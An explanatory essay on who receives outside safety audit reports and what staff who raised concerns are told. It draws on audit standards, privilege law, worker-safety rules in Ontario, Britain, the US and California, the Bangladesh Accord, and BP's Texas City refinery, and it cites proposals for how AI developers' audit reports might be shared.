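# Who Sees the Findings of Outside Safety Audits, and What Staff Who Raised Concerns Are Told

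## Who can receive a safety audit report, and why access is disputed

An outside safety audit is an examination of an organisation's safety by people it does not employ. Engineers carry out such audits at chemical plants, senior doctors at hospitals, and specialist testing groups at companies that develop artificial intelligence. An audit may also be called a review, investigation or evaluation, and it nearly always ends in a written report. The commissioning body, which is whoever ordered the audit and set its terms, usually decides who may read the report. This body may be a chief executive, a board of directors or a regulator. It draws up a distribution list, which names the people entitled to the report and the version each of them gets.

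Many audits start because a member of staff reported a problem, but that person is often not among those who receive the report. Organisations have good reasons to restrict access, but each reason applies only to some pages, and marking the whole report "confidential" restricts all of them.

### From commission to circulation

Suppose a company runs a refrigerated warehouse cooled with ammonia, a toxic gas. A technician tells her manager that the night shift keeps silencing the gas alarms. When nothing happens, she writes to the chief executive, who hires a safety engineering firm to investigate.

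The chief executive and the engineers first agree on terms of reference, a short document that sets the questions, the period covered and the records the auditors may see. If the terms cover the alarm equipment but not how managers handled reports about it, the auditors may never ask why nobody answered the technician. The company could then publish the full report without telling her the reason.

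The terms of the engagement are also a sensible place to settle who receives the report, before anyone knows whether the findings will be embarrassing. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) expects something similar in audits of American public programmes, which its *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) cover. Under GAO's *Report Distribution*, an accounting firm hired for such an audit must clarify with its client who will distribute the report. Auditors must document any limit on circulation, and they should make the report public unless the law or the terms of the engagement restrict it. The exception for the terms is wide because the client and auditor agree them between themselves. The cold store is a private company, so it need not follow these rules.

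The auditors then read maintenance records, walk the site and interview staff, often under some promise of confidentiality. They write a draft and send it to the company for a factual-accuracy check. GAO's *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials* separates technical comments, which correct facts or wording, from comments on the method, findings or conclusions. Auditors who reject a substantive objection must explain why in the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar process for audits of AI companies, with set points at which the company may correct errors and add context, and its responses on the record. Both schemes let the audited organisation respond to the draft, but neither provides for a response from the person who raised the concern, who may know the plant better than anyone consulted.

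A report is also most exposed to pressure while it is a draft. H2Tools, a hydrogen safety website, uses the example of an unnamed chemical plant that was up for sale when its regular audit came due. The company's own auditors had 35 findings, which was not an unusual number there. Managers and company lawyers pressed the audit leader to cut the number or soften the wording. He refused, and after the closing meeting his boss called to say that he would take responsibility for the draft and final reports himself. An outside auditor has no boss at the client but still has a fee to protect. Anyone who receives only the final report cannot see what was changed from the draft.

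Once the auditors sign off, copies of the report go to the people on its distribution list. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which govern in-house audit departments, require the head of audit to send the correction of any significant error to everyone who received the original, so people who never received the report don't get the correction either.

### The readers and their versions

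Readers may receive the full report, a redacted version with passages removed, or a shorter summary, which the organisation often writes itself. A redacted version is in one way more honest than a summary, because readers can see where something was left out and ask about it, which a summary doesn't allow.

The executive who commissioned the audit sees everything, usually first. The board comes next, though directors may get a briefing paper instead of the report itself. Safety staff need at least the findings they have to act on. Worker representatives, whom staff choose to act for them on health and safety, have legal rights to information in many countries. After them comes the person who raised the concern, who may get a redacted version, a letter or nothing. The rest of the workforce, who may get an email, come next, followed by the public. A regulator can often demand documents whatever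 the company prefers, so it has no fixed place in this order.

Brundage and colleagues propose unusually explicit tiers of access for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report. Other employees could get a lightly redacted version. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair, and arbitrators would settle disputes over redaction. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, an earlier paper by an overlapping group (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), also proposes letting employees read a lightly redacted report if they sign a non-disclosure agreement. Neither proposal singles out the employee whose warning prompted the audit.

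Auditors can make up for much of what a redacted report loses by publishing a redaction statement, in which they say whether anything important to their conclusions was removed. GAO's *Reporting Confidential or Sensitive Information* similarly states that auditors should disclose that they have omitted something and why, and check whether the omission could distort the results or conceal improper or illegal practices.

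### Why organisations limit access

Legal privilege protects certain communications with lawyers from compulsory disclosure. In the United Kingdom it has two forms. Legal advice privilege covers confidential exchanges between lawyer and client. Litigation privilege can extend to reports by outside experts, but only if litigation is under way or reasonably in prospect and is the dominant purpose for which the expert wrote the report. In NISG's *The Importance of Legal Privilege in Health & Safety Investigations* (2026), the solicitor Eilis Maguire advises employers to call a lawyer immediately after a serious incident and to limit circulation of documents, especially the accident investigation report. She adds that labelling a document "privileged" does not give it legal protection.

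Safety reports do not easily meet the dominant-purpose test for legal privilege. HSF Kramer's *Dominant purpose of litigation* explains why through *Waugh*, a House of Lords ruling on a claim by the widow of a train driver killed in a collision. Two officers of the railway board had reported on the crash, partly for railway safety and partly to get legal advice on the litigation they expected. The two purposes had equal weight, so the report was not privileged. In 2017 the High Court also refused privilege for a company's investigation into a whistleblower's allegations, because it found that the company mainly wanted to know whether they were true. But a year later the Court of Appeal disagreed and treated the investigation as part of preventing or defending litigation.

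Where a report has several purposes, HSF Kramer suggests that companies consider separate reports. This seems right for safety, where lawyers could receive a report on legal exposure and the people who work beside the alarms could receive one on the alarms. Lawyers also can't easily make an existing report privileged by advising on it later. Travers Smith's *The University of Dundee v Chakraborty* describes a 2023 Scottish ruling in favour of an employee who had brought a grievance and wanted the original investigation report, which the university had amended after taking legal advice. The original was not privileged when its author wrote it, and the later advice did not change that.

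Even a valid claim of privilege only gives the cold store the right to withhold the audit report. The cold store can still tell its night shift, in a new notice, that a detector does not work.

Promises of confidentiality to interviewees justify withholding less of a report than people tend to assume, partly because auditors can promise less. Acas' *Step 5*, guidance on witnesses from Britain's workplace advisory service, reserves anonymous statements for exceptional circumstances, such as a real fear of revenge, and tells investigators to warn witnesses that their names may come out in legal proceedings. A promise of confidentiality is a good reason to remove names and identifying details. In a team of four, that may mean removing whole passages, because colleagues can identify each other from details as small as who works on Tuesdays. It doesn't justify withholding a finding that rests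 on an equipment log. Acas also says that people named in a report have a right to see the parts that concern them or that depended on information they gave, and that an employer worried about third parties should consider redaction before refusing access.

People criticised in a report have a claim to fairness, which mostly affects when the report can be published. JUSTICE's *When Things Go Wrong* quotes a review led by the barrister Andrew Green, which concluded that English common law requires a fair opportunity to answer criticism before publication but prescribes no fixed procedure. Someone who had that chance when interviewed need not get another. Fairness can therefore delay a report and keep unproven accusations against a named manager out of a staff circular, but it has no bearing on findings about the condition of the detectors.

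Protecting trade secrets and security is a good reason to cut specific details from a report. GAO gives the example of computer security, where a public report could help an attacker. The auditors may then write a second, limited-use report for those who must act on the recommendations. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. That figure is a reason to monitor what outside reviewers can access, but it is little evidence of danger in letting employees, who already work at the company, read the conclusions. Homewood and colleagues also warn that readers may suspect redactions of hiding unfavourable findings, which does harm even when the suspicion is wrong.

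The effect of secrecy on candour with the auditor is harder to judge. Managers and staff may speak more freely if they believe the report will stay private, and Homewood and colleagues count this among the benefits of disclosing nothing. But the same paper lists reasons why employees hold back from reviewers, including fear of retaliation and the belief that speaking up will change nothing. Secrecy may ease that fear, but it probably strengthens the belief, because a worker who never hears what came of the last audit has little reason to be frank in the next.

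### Why staff want to read it

The simplest argument for wider access is that the people who do the work can spot auditors' mistakes. A visiting engineer with a few days on site and a stack of logs may miss that nobody fills in one of them, but an operator would know. Managers who check the draft may not know, or may not mind an error that makes them look good.

Staff also have an interest in protecting themselves. Someone who learns which detector is faulty doesn't have to wait for a budget decision before carrying a portable one or refusing to enter the room. Those who gave evidence also want to see whether the auditors used it, misread it or lost it, and everyone who watched a colleague speak up is deciding whether to do the same. A notice about the detectors is enough for self-protection, but checking how the auditors used a witness's evidence requires the relevant pages, though rarely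 the whole report.

### Acknowledgement, outcome and report

A person who raised a concern may be owed an acknowledgement, an account of the outcome, or the report itself, and the two sides in a dispute misunderstand each other when they mean different ones. An acknowledgement confirms that somebody has received the concern and will look at it. Even a sincere and prompt acknowledgement can contain no information about safety.

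Feedback tells the person who raised a concern what the organisation found, what it did, and why. Acas' *Responding to a disclosure* advises employers to keep whistleblowers informed, give them feedback, and explain why if they cannot answer a question. Some rules make a reply compulsory, but the quality of replies varies widely. City of Edinburgh Council's *Whistleblowing investigation guide* warns that feedback may only confirm that the investigation is over, that councillors have scrutinised the outcome, and that the council will carry out the recommendations. It concedes that such a brief update may look like a cover-up to the whistleblower. *A reminder about Stage 2 responses* (2024), from INWO, Scotland's whistleblowing officer for the health service, describes replies that left out most of the detail in the investigation report. As a result, people could not tell how investigators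 had reached their findings and were more likely to escalate the case. INWO recommends checking whether the letter would make sense to someone who has not read the report.

Lawyers often advise employers to disclose less. In 2025 Australia's Fair Work Commission ordered an employer to produce an external investigation report that a law firm had commissioned. According to Ashurst's *Australia's Fair Work Commission orders production of external investigation report*, the employer had not shown that legal advice was the dominant purpose, and its outcome letter would have waived privilege anyway by disclosing the evidence behind the findings. That letter went to the employee under investigation, but the same risk applies to any outcome letter. Ashurst advises employers who want to keep privilege to avoid summarising evidence or reasoning, whereas the Scottish officer wants the reasoning explained.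 An employer can satisfy both only by keeping the legal advice in a separate document and claiming no privilege over the investigation.

People generally have a weaker claim to the full report than to anything less they might request. In the American private sector, according to Chambers and Partners' *HR Internal Investigations 2026* (2026), neither the complainant nor the accused has a general legal right to a copy of an internal personnel investigation, though employers typically tell both the overall result.

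### One report, four texts

In the cold store case, the engineers deliver a 40-page report. They found that operators had silenced the alarms on 41 of the last 90 nights, and that three of the twelve detectors could not pick up ammonia at a dangerous level. In the spring, the operations director had turned down a quotation for new detectors. The report contains nine recommendations and an appendix listing every piece of evidence. The chief executive and the company's lawyer get the full report.

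The board gets a four-page paper written by the operations director. It lists the nine recommendations, marks six as complete and rates the remaining risk "amber", but leaves out the quotation. The board members cannot check whether the amber rating was the engineers' or the operations director's, or whether the engineers would agree that six jobs are finished. They also do not know that there was a refusal, so they cannot ask him about it.

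Worker representatives get a redacted version. The lawyer has removed the witnesses' names, a plan of the shut-off valves, the evidence appendix, and one paragraph marked as commercially sensitive. The report is still useful because it gives the figure of 41 nights and identifies the three detectors. But the representatives cannot tell whether the missing paragraph contains a supplier's price or a manager's decision. It contains both, and only the price had a claim to protection. Without the appendix, they also cannot see where the figure of 41 came from.

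Everyone else, including the technician, gets a one-paragraph email stating that an independent review found the refrigeration systems broadly sound and that the company is already acting on some recommendations. The night shift cannot learn from it which three detectors to distrust, or whether "broadly sound" was the engineers' phrase. The technician cannot find out whether the engineers used the list of dates she gave them.

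The count of 41 nights on which operators silenced alarms comes from the control-room log. The true number is higher, because operators also silence alarms at a plant-room panel that keeps no log. The technician would have seen the mistake at once, but nobody has shown her the figure.

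## Worker safety rules that give staff the findings

The cold-store technician would have a much stronger right to the findings in Ontario, Canada. Employers there must pass on the safety findings of almost any report they hold, no matter who wrote it or why. Most other places give staff narrower rights. In Britain the right belongs mainly to union representatives, and the US federal rule covers only sites that handle dangerous chemicals in bulk. California has a stricter rule for oil refineries, and the industry spent seven years trying to loosen it.

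Under these rules, a person who raised a concern gets the findings only as a member of the workforce, if she gets them at all. This helps her, because she doesn't have to prove that she is a whistleblower or admit that she complained.

### Ontario: any safety report the employer holds

Two clauses in section 25(2) of Ontario's *Occupational Health and Safety Act* (1990) require employers to share the results of safety reports. Under clause (l), an employer that has "a report respecting occupational health and safety" must give the results to the joint health and safety committee, made up of workers and managers, or at smaller workplaces to a health and safety representative. If the report is in writing, the employer must also provide a copy of the portions that concern health and safety. The committee does not have to ask. Under clause (m), the employer must also tell workers the results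 without being asked, and must give copies of the same portions to any worker who requests them.

Both duties apply to any report the employer has, whether it came from an insurer, a consultant or a parent company's engineers, and even if the employer meant nobody else to see it. An employer that hears the findings only in a meeting still has to pass on the results, since only the duty to provide copies depends on the report being in writing. The Act's definition of "worker" covers nearly anyone who performs work or supplies services for pay, so a contractor who maintains the gas detectors has the same right to the findings as an employee. The Act applies to farms and teachers only where regulations extend it to them.

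Neither clause lists exceptions or sets a deadline. Elsewhere in the Act, an employer that wants to keep an ingredient off a chemical's safety data sheet can file a claim that it is confidential business information, and workers and unions can appeal the decision. There is no equivalent procedure for reports. The main limit is that the clauses cover only the "portions" of a report that concern health and safety, so the employer can withhold a chapter on what the warehouse might sell for. But the employer also makes the first decision about which portions qualify, and it has an obvious motive to interpret the word narrowly.

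Ontario's rules expressly exclude only harassment findings. Since September 2016, the results of a harassment investigation, and any report written for it, have not counted as a health and safety report under section 25(2), so neither the committee nor other workers can claim them. The employer must give the results and any corrective action in writing to the worker who complained, and to the alleged harasser if that person also works there, but the complainant has no right to the report itself. Someone who complains about a gas alarm can read the report, but these clauses don't require the employer to answer them personally.

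The rules treat workplace violence as a safety matter. An employer must assess the risk of violence and give the committee or representative a copy of any written assessment. If there is neither a committee nor a representative, the employer must tell workers the results and either provide copies on request or explain how to get them.

### What the technician could obtain

If the cold store were in Ontario, the one-paragraph email to staff would not satisfy clause (m). The count of silenced alarms and the three faulty detectors are results, which the company would have to give to the whole workforce. The technician could also ask for copies of the relevant portions without giving a reason.

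Most of the report would qualify. The findings on alarms and detectors and the nine recommendations clearly concern health and safety. The evidence appendix probably does too, because a reader cannot judge the findings without it. The paragraph on the operations director's refusal to buy new detectors is more open to dispute, because the company's lawyer might call it a budget matter. That argument seems weak, since the refusal helps explain why three detectors did not work.

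The company could remove the supplier's price. It could usually remove the witnesses' names too, since a witness's identity, unlike what the witness saw, generally isn't safety information. The plan of the shut-off valves is harder to withhold, because it plainly concerns safety and clause (m) has no security exception. The company might sensibly offer to show her the plan on site instead of giving her a copy, though that is hard to reconcile with the clause's wording.

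Legal privilege would still protect a lawyer's letter about the company's liability, because Canadian courts do not read a statute as overriding privilege unless the wording is clear. The company would find it much harder to claim privilege for engineering work that the chief executive ordered to find out whether the alarms were safe. A company that anticipated this might have its law firm hire the engineers and keep the only copy of the report, and argue that the report was never in the employer's possession. This argument may well fail, since a lawyer normally holds such documents on the client's behalf, but the technician could challenge it only if she knew the report existed.

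If she had also complained that her manager ridiculed her for speaking up, an investigation of that complaint could fall under the harassment exclusion. She would then get the outcome in writing, but the company could withhold the investigator's report.

A request also cannot get her an explanation of why managers ignored her first warning if the terms of reference left that question out. The clauses do not oblige the company to commission work on it, and they do not give her a say over the draft.

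She would, however, finally see the figure of 41 nights and could point out that it was too low. The company would not have to answer her personally, so her best route would be through the committee. An Ontario employer must respond in writing within 21 days to a committee's written recommendation. She would also know which three detectors had failed, which matters because a worker in Ontario can refuse work if she has reason to believe that equipment or the condition of the workplace is likely to endanger her.

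### Britain: through the union representative

A British technician would have to get the findings through somebody else. The *Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977* give rights to safety representatives, whom a recognised trade union appoints from among the employees. Separate regulations from 1996 cover consultation where there are no such representatives.

The first of the two entitlements in Regulation 7 is to documents. A representative who gives reasonable notice may inspect and copy any relevant document that safety legislation requires the employer to keep, apart from the health records of an identifiable person. This usually does not cover a consultant's report that the employer chose to commission.

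The second right is to information. An employer must make available whatever it knows that representatives need to carry out their functions, which include investigating complaints from the employees they represent. A complaint can therefore widen what the representative is able to demand. Once the technician has complained to her representative about the silenced alarms, he needs the engineers' findings on them to investigate.

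It is less clear whether he can insist on the report itself, because an employer could argue that a good summary meets the duty to provide information. But regulation 7(3) exempts documents, or parts of documents, that are unrelated to health, safety or welfare, and this exemption would be pointless if the duty never covered documents.

There are five exceptions to the duty to provide information:

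- information whose disclosure would be against the interests of national security;
- information that legislation prohibits the employer from disclosing;
- information that relates specifically to an individual who has not consented;
- information whose disclosure would cause substantial injury to the business, for reasons other than its effect on health, safety or welfare at work;
- information that the employer obtained for the purpose of legal proceedings.

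The exception for commercial harm is well drafted. Because of its words about health, safety and welfare, an employer can't withhold a finding of faulty detectors just because the news would frighten off customers. It has to point to some other kind of harm, such as the loss of a trade secret. The exception for individuals is easier to abuse. The operations director could refuse his consent, and the company could then treat the rejected quotation as information about him and withhold it. But the company could still disclose that it had turned the quotation down, which is what the night shift needs to know.

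The main weakness for the person who complained is that she depends on the representative. The 1977 Regulations give him functions but no duty to carry them out, so he may decline to investigate, or obtain the findings and not tell her. Enforcement is also weak. A representative can go to an employment tribunal if the employer refuses him time off or pay for the role, but not if it refuses him information. The Health and Safety Executive (the national regulator) or another enforcing authority deals with refusals of information.

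Section 28 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 generally stops government inspectors from disclosing what they learn through their legal powers, but subsection (8) makes an exception for staff. When necessary to keep employees adequately informed about matters affecting their health, safety and welfare, an inspector must give them or their representatives factual information about the premises and tell them what action he has taken or plans to take. The inspector must give the employer the same information.

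Employees do not have to ask an inspector for this information, but the inspector decides when giving it is necessary. An inspector who had read the engineers' report could tell the night shift that three detectors did not work. The subsection does not give the night shift a right to see the report, and it does not help them if an inspector never visits.

### Chemical plants and Californian refineries

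The main American rule is 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, which the government publishes online in the eCFR. It applies to sites that hold more than a threshold quantity of certain substances. The threshold for pure ammonia is 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so the rule could cover a large cold store. Employers must give employees and their representatives access to process hazard analyses, which are studies of what could go wrong in a process, and to "all other information required to be developed" under the rule.

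California refineries have their own rule, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, which took effect in October 2017. The two rules treat the main documents as follows.

| Document | US federal rule | California refinery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Process hazard analysis | Employees and representatives have access. The employer must tell affected staff what it will do about the recommendations. | The report is available in the work area to anyone who works there. |
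| Incident investigation report | The employer must go through it with staff whose jobs are relevant to the findings, including contractors' staff. | Affected employees receive it automatically and can ask to go through it with the employer. Others at the facility can read it, and representatives get it on request. |
| Compliance audit, every three years | Staff have access under the general right to required information. | Employees and representatives have access. The employer must answer their written comments within 60 days. |
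| Safety culture assessment, at least every five years | No such requirement. | Employees, representatives and participating contractors must receive or have access to it within 60 days of completion, without asking. |
| Trade secrets | Staff still have access, under procedures that allow confidentiality agreements. | Staff still have access, and the employer may require a confidentiality agreement. |

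Under both rules, an employer can't withhold a safety document from staff because it contains a trade secret. The employer can make readers promise not to share the secret, which protects the business from competitors while still letting an operator learn what is in the pipe.

The words "required to be developed" leave a gap in the federal rule. An employer must check its compliance at least every three years and report the findings, so that report is required information and staff can see it. A further study that the employer orders on its own initiative is probably not required information, so, oddly, a company that commissions more safety work than the law demands can keep the extra findings to itself. The cold store's engineers were investigating one complaint. Unless their work also served as the three-yearly audit or was part of another required analysis, the company could argue that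 the technician had no right to see it.

California's refinery rule is worded a little more broadly. It gives employees and their representatives access to all documents or information that the employer has "developed or collected" under the rule, which should cover material that an outsider supplies. It is still narrower than Ontario's test, which requires only that the employer possess the material.

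The safety culture assessment comes closest to addressing the question that was never asked at the cold store. It must evaluate how well the refinery's hazard reporting system works, how the employer responds to reports, whether bonus schemes discourage reporting, and whether safety takes priority in an emergency. The team must include at least one employee representative and consult someone with expertise in assessing safety culture in refineries. That expert may be an employee, so the rule does not guarantee an outside audit.

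The team has 90 days after the assessment to write its report, and the refinery manager must sign it. The employer then has 24 months to carry out corrective actions, and within three years of the report the team must assess in writing whether those actions worked. Staff are entitled to the original report, the action plan and the follow-up. Contractors who take part must pass these documents to their own employees within 14 days. Workers can therefore compare what the employer promised with what it did, which few of the other rules allow.

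The California Department of Industrial Relations rule also addresses two failures in the cold-store story. The first is the wrong count of silenced alarms. Compliance auditors at a refinery must consult experienced operators and record what they learn from them. An employee who still finds a mistake in the report can send a written comment, and the employer must reply. The second is the operations director's hidden refusal. A refinery employer that rejects a recommendation from an audit or hazard study must show in writing that the analysis behind it contains material factual errors, or that the recommendation is unrelated to process safety or infeasible. Cost alone does not make a recommendation infeasible. The employer must also ask the team members to comment on the rejection.

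Refinery workers can report hazards anonymously too, and a written hazard report must get a written response within 30 days.

California wrote these rules after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, when some 15,000 people sought medical treatment. In 2019 the refiners' lobby group, the Western States Petroleum Association, sued, calling the rules unclear and invalid. According to LAist's *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules*, regulators settled in 2024 by agreeing to pursue changes.

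The department's draft amendments, *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025), would have required an employee representative to be an employee at the site. Under the existing definition, the representative can be the local or international union. The draft would also have let an employer meet its duty to allow "effective participation" by giving notice of a safety activity and considering what the participants told it.

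The state's standards board unanimously rejected the changes on 18 September 2026, according to *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant ‘safety’ plans* (Gruenberg, 2026), an article in a labour-movement newspaper. Gruenberg describes the settlement as barring union representatives and other workers from the reviews, but the draft would still have let workers at the site take part, and it seems to have left the right of access to documents intact.

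Even so, changing who counts as a representative would have affected access. A hazard analysis can run to hundreds of technical pages, and the person best able to find a flaw in it may be a specialist at union headquarters who has never worked at that refinery. If only employees on site can be representatives, they can still request the documents, but fewer people who understand them can do so.

The 2017 rule therefore stands, but it is a regulation, so the board can amend it. California's environmental agency has already changed its companion rule for refineries. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2026) lists the process for employee participation among the revisions. A union-backed bill, SB 966, proposed to write the workplace rights into statute. Its text, reproduced by CalMatters, includes access to documents, even those that might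 contain trade secrets. The oil lobby objected that the bill would override the settlement, and a lobbyist complained of "regulatory and legislative whiplash". LAist reported in the summer of 2026 that the bill had cleared a key fiscal committee.

### ISO 45001: a company's own audit programme

Companies outside these jurisdictions often cite ISO 45001, the 2018 international standard for managing health and safety at work. It is voluntary, though many firms pay an outside body to certify that they follow it. Clause 9.2.2 requires an organisation to report audit results to the relevant managers, and to report relevant results to workers, any workers' representatives and other interested parties.

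The clause covers the results of the company's internal audit programme, including audits that the company hires outsiders to carry out. It does not cover the report that a certification body writes when it decides whether to certify the company, or a special investigation that a chief executive orders outside the programme, as happened at the cold store.

Under the standard, workers should get the relevant results without asking, but they have no right to a copy of the report. The standard lists no exceptions, but the company decides which results are relevant and can leave out the rest. If it tells workers too little, a certification auditor can record a failure to meet the standard. The standard itself gives workers no comparable remedy.

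### Garment factories in Bangladesh and Karachi

The Bangladesh Accord went further than any of these rules by making engineers' reports public. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The next month, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement under which independent engineers would inspect the factories that supplied the brands.

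Before inspections began, the contract specified who would receive each report without having to request it. The safety inspector had two weeks after an inspection to write the report. It then went to the factory's managers, its health and safety committee, worker representatives where there was a union, the brands that had signed, and the steering committee that ran the scheme. If the inspector thought the factory had no functioning health and safety committee, the report went to the unions that had signed the Accord.

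The inspector then had to publish the report within six weeks, together with the factory's repair plan if there was one. Managers had some time to prepare a response but could not prevent publication. If the inspector found a severe and imminent danger, he had to tell the managers, the worker representatives and the signatory unions immediately.

The Accord was less specific about complainants. It called for a process through which workers could raise safety concerns with the inspector safely and confidentially, but it set no rules for what they should be told or by when. In practice, the Accord's staff investigated complaints, reported the outcome to the complainant and published summaries of resolved cases without the worker's name. The engineers' reports on buildings were also public, so a worker who had complained about a cracked column could look up the report on that building.

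In August 2012, Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. RINA, an Italian certification company, issued it based on an inspection by a local subcontractor. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people. Survivors described locked exits and barred windows.

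Customers could see that the factory had a certificate, but only the certifier and its client had the audit report, and the workers had no right to read it. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of setting the fire. Checking that people can get out of a burning building is one of a safety audit's most basic purposes, even though no audit could be expected to predict arson.

The workers already knew that doors were locked. If the report described the exits as satisfactory, workers who read it could have seen that it was wrong and told the buyers. It is impossible to know whether anyone would have listened, in three weeks or at all. The case is good evidence that a private certificate can miss a lethal defect, but much weaker evidence that disclosure would have saved lives.

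The Accord's record does not settle the question either. Its inspectors found tens of thousands of hazards and factories repaired most of them, but the Accord changed several things at once. Brands had to ensure that repairs were financially feasible and stop doing business with suppliers that refused to make them. Publication probably added to the pressure, because a brand could see when a rival's supplier was falling behind, but nobody can separate the effect of publication from the effect of threatening suppliers with lost orders.

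### An experiment with factory safety committees

The best experimental evidence from these factories is about the committees that receive such reports. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), the economist Laura Boudreau studied 84 Bangladeshi garment factories that supplied members of the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a separate scheme that brands ran without unions as partners. Bangladeshi law already required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but compliance was often poor. Boudreau randomly assigned 41 of the factories to a programme in which the brands actively enforced this law, and compared them with the other 43.

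Enforcement had modest benefits. Factories in the programme complied better with the law, their committees became more effective, and measures of safety improved. Boudreau found no significant loss of productivity. Most of the improvement came from factories that were already better managed, so the programme did the least for the worse-managed factories, which probably needed it most.

Boudreau's experiment tested committees but did not vary who received inspection reports, so it cannot show whether a committee that has the engineers' findings does better than one that doesn't. It is still relevant to the legal rules because Ontario and the Accord both rely on a committee to receive the report and act on it. If a committee exists but does not function, an employer can give it the full report and nothing may be done. Ontario's clause (m) and the Accord's publication rule both guard against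 this by letting workers read the findings for themselves.

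## BP Texas City before and after the 2005 explosion

The head of BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, hired outside consultants to find out what staff thought about safety. In January 2005 the consultants reported widespread fear of a catastrophe. The site's leaders had accepted the findings, and two senior refining executives had seen the main ones, before an explosion on 23 March killed 15 workers and injured 180. The official account of the survey mentions no briefing for the hourly workers who took part.

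The explosion happened as operators restarted a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. They overfilled a 164-foot tower until the liquid stood nearly 20 times higher than it should have, according to BP's first investigation, as described in Petroleum News' *BP accepts responsibility for explosion* (2005). The excess ran into a blowdown stack, an old kind of vent that opened straight to the air, rather than a flare, which would have burned the vapour off. A vapour cloud spread along the ground and caught fire, probably from an idling truck. All 15 people killed worked for contractors and were in or near temporary office trailers, some only 121 feet from the release.

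### What staff told the Telos Group

Don Parus, the head of the site, ordered the study in late 2004, after an accident that September had killed two workers. He wanted the "brutal facts" about the site's management and culture. The consultants, a safety culture firm called the Telos Group, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Supervisors made up 69 of the 112 interviewees, and some of the others sat on the site's leadership team.

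Staff said production and budgets came first at the refinery. They named time pressure and understaffing as major causes of accidents, and many thought the poor equipment was getting worse because inspection and training were underfunded. *Two Internal BP Report Highly Critical of Company's Safety Practices* (2005), a blog post, reproduces some of their written comments. Several people worried about thinning pipes, and one asked for a complete assessment of the site with metallurgists. The consultants told managers they had never seen such "intensity of worry" among the people closest to the valves. Senior contractors' staff also pointed out hazards they said other plants in the area did not have.

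Belli (2005) reported in the Houston Chronicle article *BP's own audit finds big lapses in management* that nearly 92% of respondents said their own commitment to safety had improved over the previous two years. But they ranked making money as management's first priority and people as its last.

The findings on speaking up were just as bad. Staff who had been hurt felt blamed, and thought that investigators were too quick to settle on operator error. One wrote that after an incident the company would add detail to the procedure and "fire the victim". Others said they had pointed out a dangerous condition and been told that the unit could not be shut down at that time. The refinery's own safety plan, which managers finished on 15 March 2005, listed as a key risk that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". Workers at Texas City therefore had little reason to report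 faults, since they could expect either blame or no action.

### Who received the findings

Telos dated its report 21 January 2005. The site's leadership team reviewed it and accepted the findings.

In mid-February, refinery managers presented the main findings in Houston to Mike Hoffman, BP's group vice-president for refining, and Pat Gower, who ran refining in the United States. The slides covered the refinery's condition, the budget cuts, the pressure to produce, the inadequate training and the three deaths of 2004. They gave the plant a "D" for mechanical availability, a measure of how often its equipment is fit to run. The managers asked BP to restore another $41 million of cut spending, but only in the 2006 budget.

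It is less clear what anyone above Hoffman knew. CBS News' *The Explosion At Texas City* (2006) reported that Parus had shown superiors in London a report on the workers' fears. John Manzoni, the chief executive of refining and marketing, testified that he learned of serious safety concerns only on the day of the explosion. That is hard to accept as it stands, because in October 2004 Parus had given him and other senior executives a presentation that included photographs of the dead. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the presentation attributed the deaths mainly to workers' casual attitude to rules and risk. Manzoni also made the narrower claim that nobody had known the level of risk. He may have believed it, and there is no firm evidence that he had read the Telos report.

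Supervisors had to wait until 17 March for Parus to send them all a summary of the results. He admitted that the facts had been hard to digest and accepted responsibility for them. He also told them that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever", that the refinery had made more than $1 billion in 2004, and that an executive had raised everyone's bonus scores. A supervisor could reasonably have found the message reassuring.

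The U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes no summary, meeting or notice for anyone below that level, including the hourly workers who had filled in the survey and the contractors' staff who had spoken to the consultants. Some supervisors may have passed on what they had learned, but they had only six days to do it. The federal process safety rule was little help, since it did not require a survey of this kind.

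### The review BP kept in the family

On 17 May 2005, less than two months after the explosion, BP put an interim accident report on its website. BP's investigators blamed the unit's managers for poor supervision and its operators for not following procedures, but also concluded that a flare would have made the accident less severe. BP announced disciplinary action the same day and eventually fired six people.

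A second inquiry was already under way. BP wanted assurance that the refinery was safe to run, and a team led by James Stanley, a former senior official at the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, had begun reviewing it on 9 May. ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture* (2005) dates BP's order for the review to June, but the team's final report is dated 15 June. Although Stanley was an outsider, ten of the team's 17 members were managers from other BP refineries or from headquarters, so the review was not an outside audit.

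The insiders listed about 50 problems, including a general lack of awareness of risk and a "deep-seated lack of respect for contractors". They found that managers had failed to learn from earlier audits, and that supervisors and staff were still not consistently following the rules for hazardous work weeks after 15 people had died. The team thought the refinery's procedures were mostly sound, but that nobody could rely on them until senior managers changed their behaviour significantly. Stanley still called BP "a stand-up company" when Belli interviewed him.

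That summer the Houston Chronicle asked to see the review. Colin Maclean, who had become plant manager in May, refused and called it a "family" report. It is unclear whether he meant to include the workforce, and nothing in the press coverage suggests that hourly staff had received a copy. They had a practical need for one, because the refinery had a major hydrogen fire on 28 July and another incident on 10 August that led to an order for people in the town to stay indoors.

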